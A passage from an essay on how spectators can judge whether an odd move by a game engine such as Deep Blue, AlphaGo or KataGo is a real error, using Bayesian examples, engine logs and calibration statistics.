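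The bishop move that made Kasparov suspicious was sound. In *Deep Blue's cheating move*, Albert Silver (2015) gave the top engines of the day the position from one move earlier. They all chose the pawn capture Deep Blue had played, and one gave the same bishop move as its follow-up. Some later accounts confuse this game with the one in which Deep Blue played a random move. TIME, for example, suggests that the random move may have prompted the cheating accusation.

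### Does loose play mean the engine is winning?

After AlphaGo's second win, Irpan offered spectators a rule: if the engine is fighting for every point, the human still has a chance, but if it starts to play loosely, the human should be very afraid. The rule treats loose play as a sign that the engine rates its position as won.

In Althöfer's race program, with 32 random games per move, Black began with a lazy single step in 16% of games when it could win the race and 4% when it was bound to lose. Suppose an observer can't see the lanes and at first thinks Black is equally likely to be winning or losing. After seeing Black begin with a lazy step, the observer should put the chance that Black is winning at about 81%.

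But the published races include only two that Black loses, 6-vs-3 and 6-vs-4. In 6-vs-2 and 6-vs-1, White always finishes before Black can cover six squares. Black loses every random game whichever step it takes first, so the program chooses by a coin flip. Adding these two races raises the rate of lazy steps in lost races to 27%. An observer who sees the same lazy step would then lower the estimated chance that Black is winning from 50% to 38%.

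Loose play is therefore a sign that the engine rates the game as one-sided, but an observer can't tell from it which side is ahead. After AlphaGo collapsed in the fourth game of its match, the commentator Chris Garlock kept asking Michael Redmond during the fifth whether its odd moves meant that it was collapsing again. AlphaGo won, and Irpan noted that the questionable moves had appeared only when it was ahead. People were taking aggressive moves as a sign that AlphaGo was losing and slack ones as a sign that it was winning. Irpan had by then softened this rule, and thought there was some correlation but that it was far from clear-cut.

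If a spectator can see who is ahead, they can rule out one of the two directions, and the rule works fairly well for an engine that plays only to win. It works less well for KataGo, whose score term rewards it for keeping points, so tidy play by KataGo doesn't mean that the game is close. Even at its best, the rule reveals only the engine's evaluation of the position. That evaluation was wrong in KataGo's ring games, so a spectator who applied the rule there would have misjudged the position too.

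### How likely is a real error?

Bayes' rule, which updates a probability given new evidence, shows what the judgment of an odd move depends on. The figures in this example are illustrative.

Suppose an engine is winning and rates its position at 99%. In a share q of such positions it has missed a danger, such as an attack on a group that it rates as safe. When there is no such danger, 20% of its moves look odd to the observer, and all of them are harmless. When it has missed a danger, 60% of its moves look odd, and all of those are real errors because they ignore the danger. The chance that an odd-looking move is a real error is then

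0.6q / (0.6q + 0.2(1 − q))

Suppose the observer also sees the engine's estimate after the move. The estimate holds steady 99% of the time when there is no danger and 95% of the time when the engine has missed one. The second figure is high because an engine that overlooked the danger before its move will usually overlook it afterwards too.

| Share of positions with a missed danger (q) | Chance of a real error after an odd move | If the estimate then holds steady | If the estimate then falls |
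|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.15% |
| 1% | 2.9% | 2.8% | 13% |
| 10% | 25% | 24% | 63% |
| 50% | 75% | 74% | 94% |

Whether the observer should trust an odd move depends mostly on how often the engine misjudges positions like this one. The top row corresponds to Yudkowsky's original argument, in which an odd move is almost never an error. The bottom row is closer to a game in which someone is deliberately building a ring against KataGo. The observer should trust the move in the first case but not in the second, even if the same engine makes the same kind of move in both.

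If the engine's estimate stays steady after the move, the observer's conclusion hardly changes in any row. The engine chose the move largely because it rated the resulting position highly, so a high rating afterwards mostly repeats the judgement the observer is trying to check. A fall in the estimate is much more informative, though it may come too late to help the engine.

The observer's skill also matters. If a beginner finds 60% of the engine's moves odd even when there is no danger, a move's oddness is not evidence of an error, and the chance of an error stays at q.

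Even a weak player can sometimes check a move independently, for example by counting the empty points around a group that the engine is ignoring. Suppose an observer using this count detects a real danger 80% of the time and raises a false alarm 5% of the time. With q at 10%, an odd move has a 25% chance of being an error before the check. That chance falls to about 7% if the observer finds no danger and rises to 84% if they find one. Such a check is realistic for KataGo's rings, since a person with a few months' experience might have found the moves that would have saved one of them.

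### What the observer can still use

The engine's stated objective is the easiest thing to check, and it determines which losses matter. Giving away two points in a won endgame means little for AlphaGo or Leela Zero but needs more explanation for KataGo. The objective can't explain a move that the search didn't choose, such as Deep Blue's rook move.

The engine's estimates and its expected continuation are more useful together. The continuation is the line of play the engine predicts after its move. If the observer fears a particular reply, the line may show how the engine would answer it. If the reply isn't in the line, the observer can play it on the board and see whether the estimate drops. A mismatch between the move the engine planned and the move it played points to a fault in the program. Checking for a mismatch would have exposed the bug immediately in the first game against Kasparov.

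An engine's log can explain much about a strange move, as does Deep Blue's log for the disputed bishop move, which Hyatt posted in the forum thread. Deep Blue at first rated a queen move highest, at 55 on its internal scale. When it searched one step deeper, the queen move fell to 32, and the bishop move replaced it at 37. Kasparov didn't have this log during the match. Joel Benjamin, the grandmaster who helped train Deep Blue, commented under Albert Silver's article that IBM later put the logs on its website. Another reader objected that IBM could have edited them first. Hyatt's own test partly answers this objection, because another engine, Crafty, also ranked the queen move first and then switched to the bishop move.

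The best guide to q is the engine's past calibration, or how often it has won from positions with a given rating. But rare failures take many games to detect. If an engine has won all n games in which it reached a rating of 99%, its failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Leela Zero's 200 straight wins against a weak network are therefore compatible with a failure rate of 1.5%. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 games without a loss. As with the tests of resignation, the games must also be played to the end against similar opponents.
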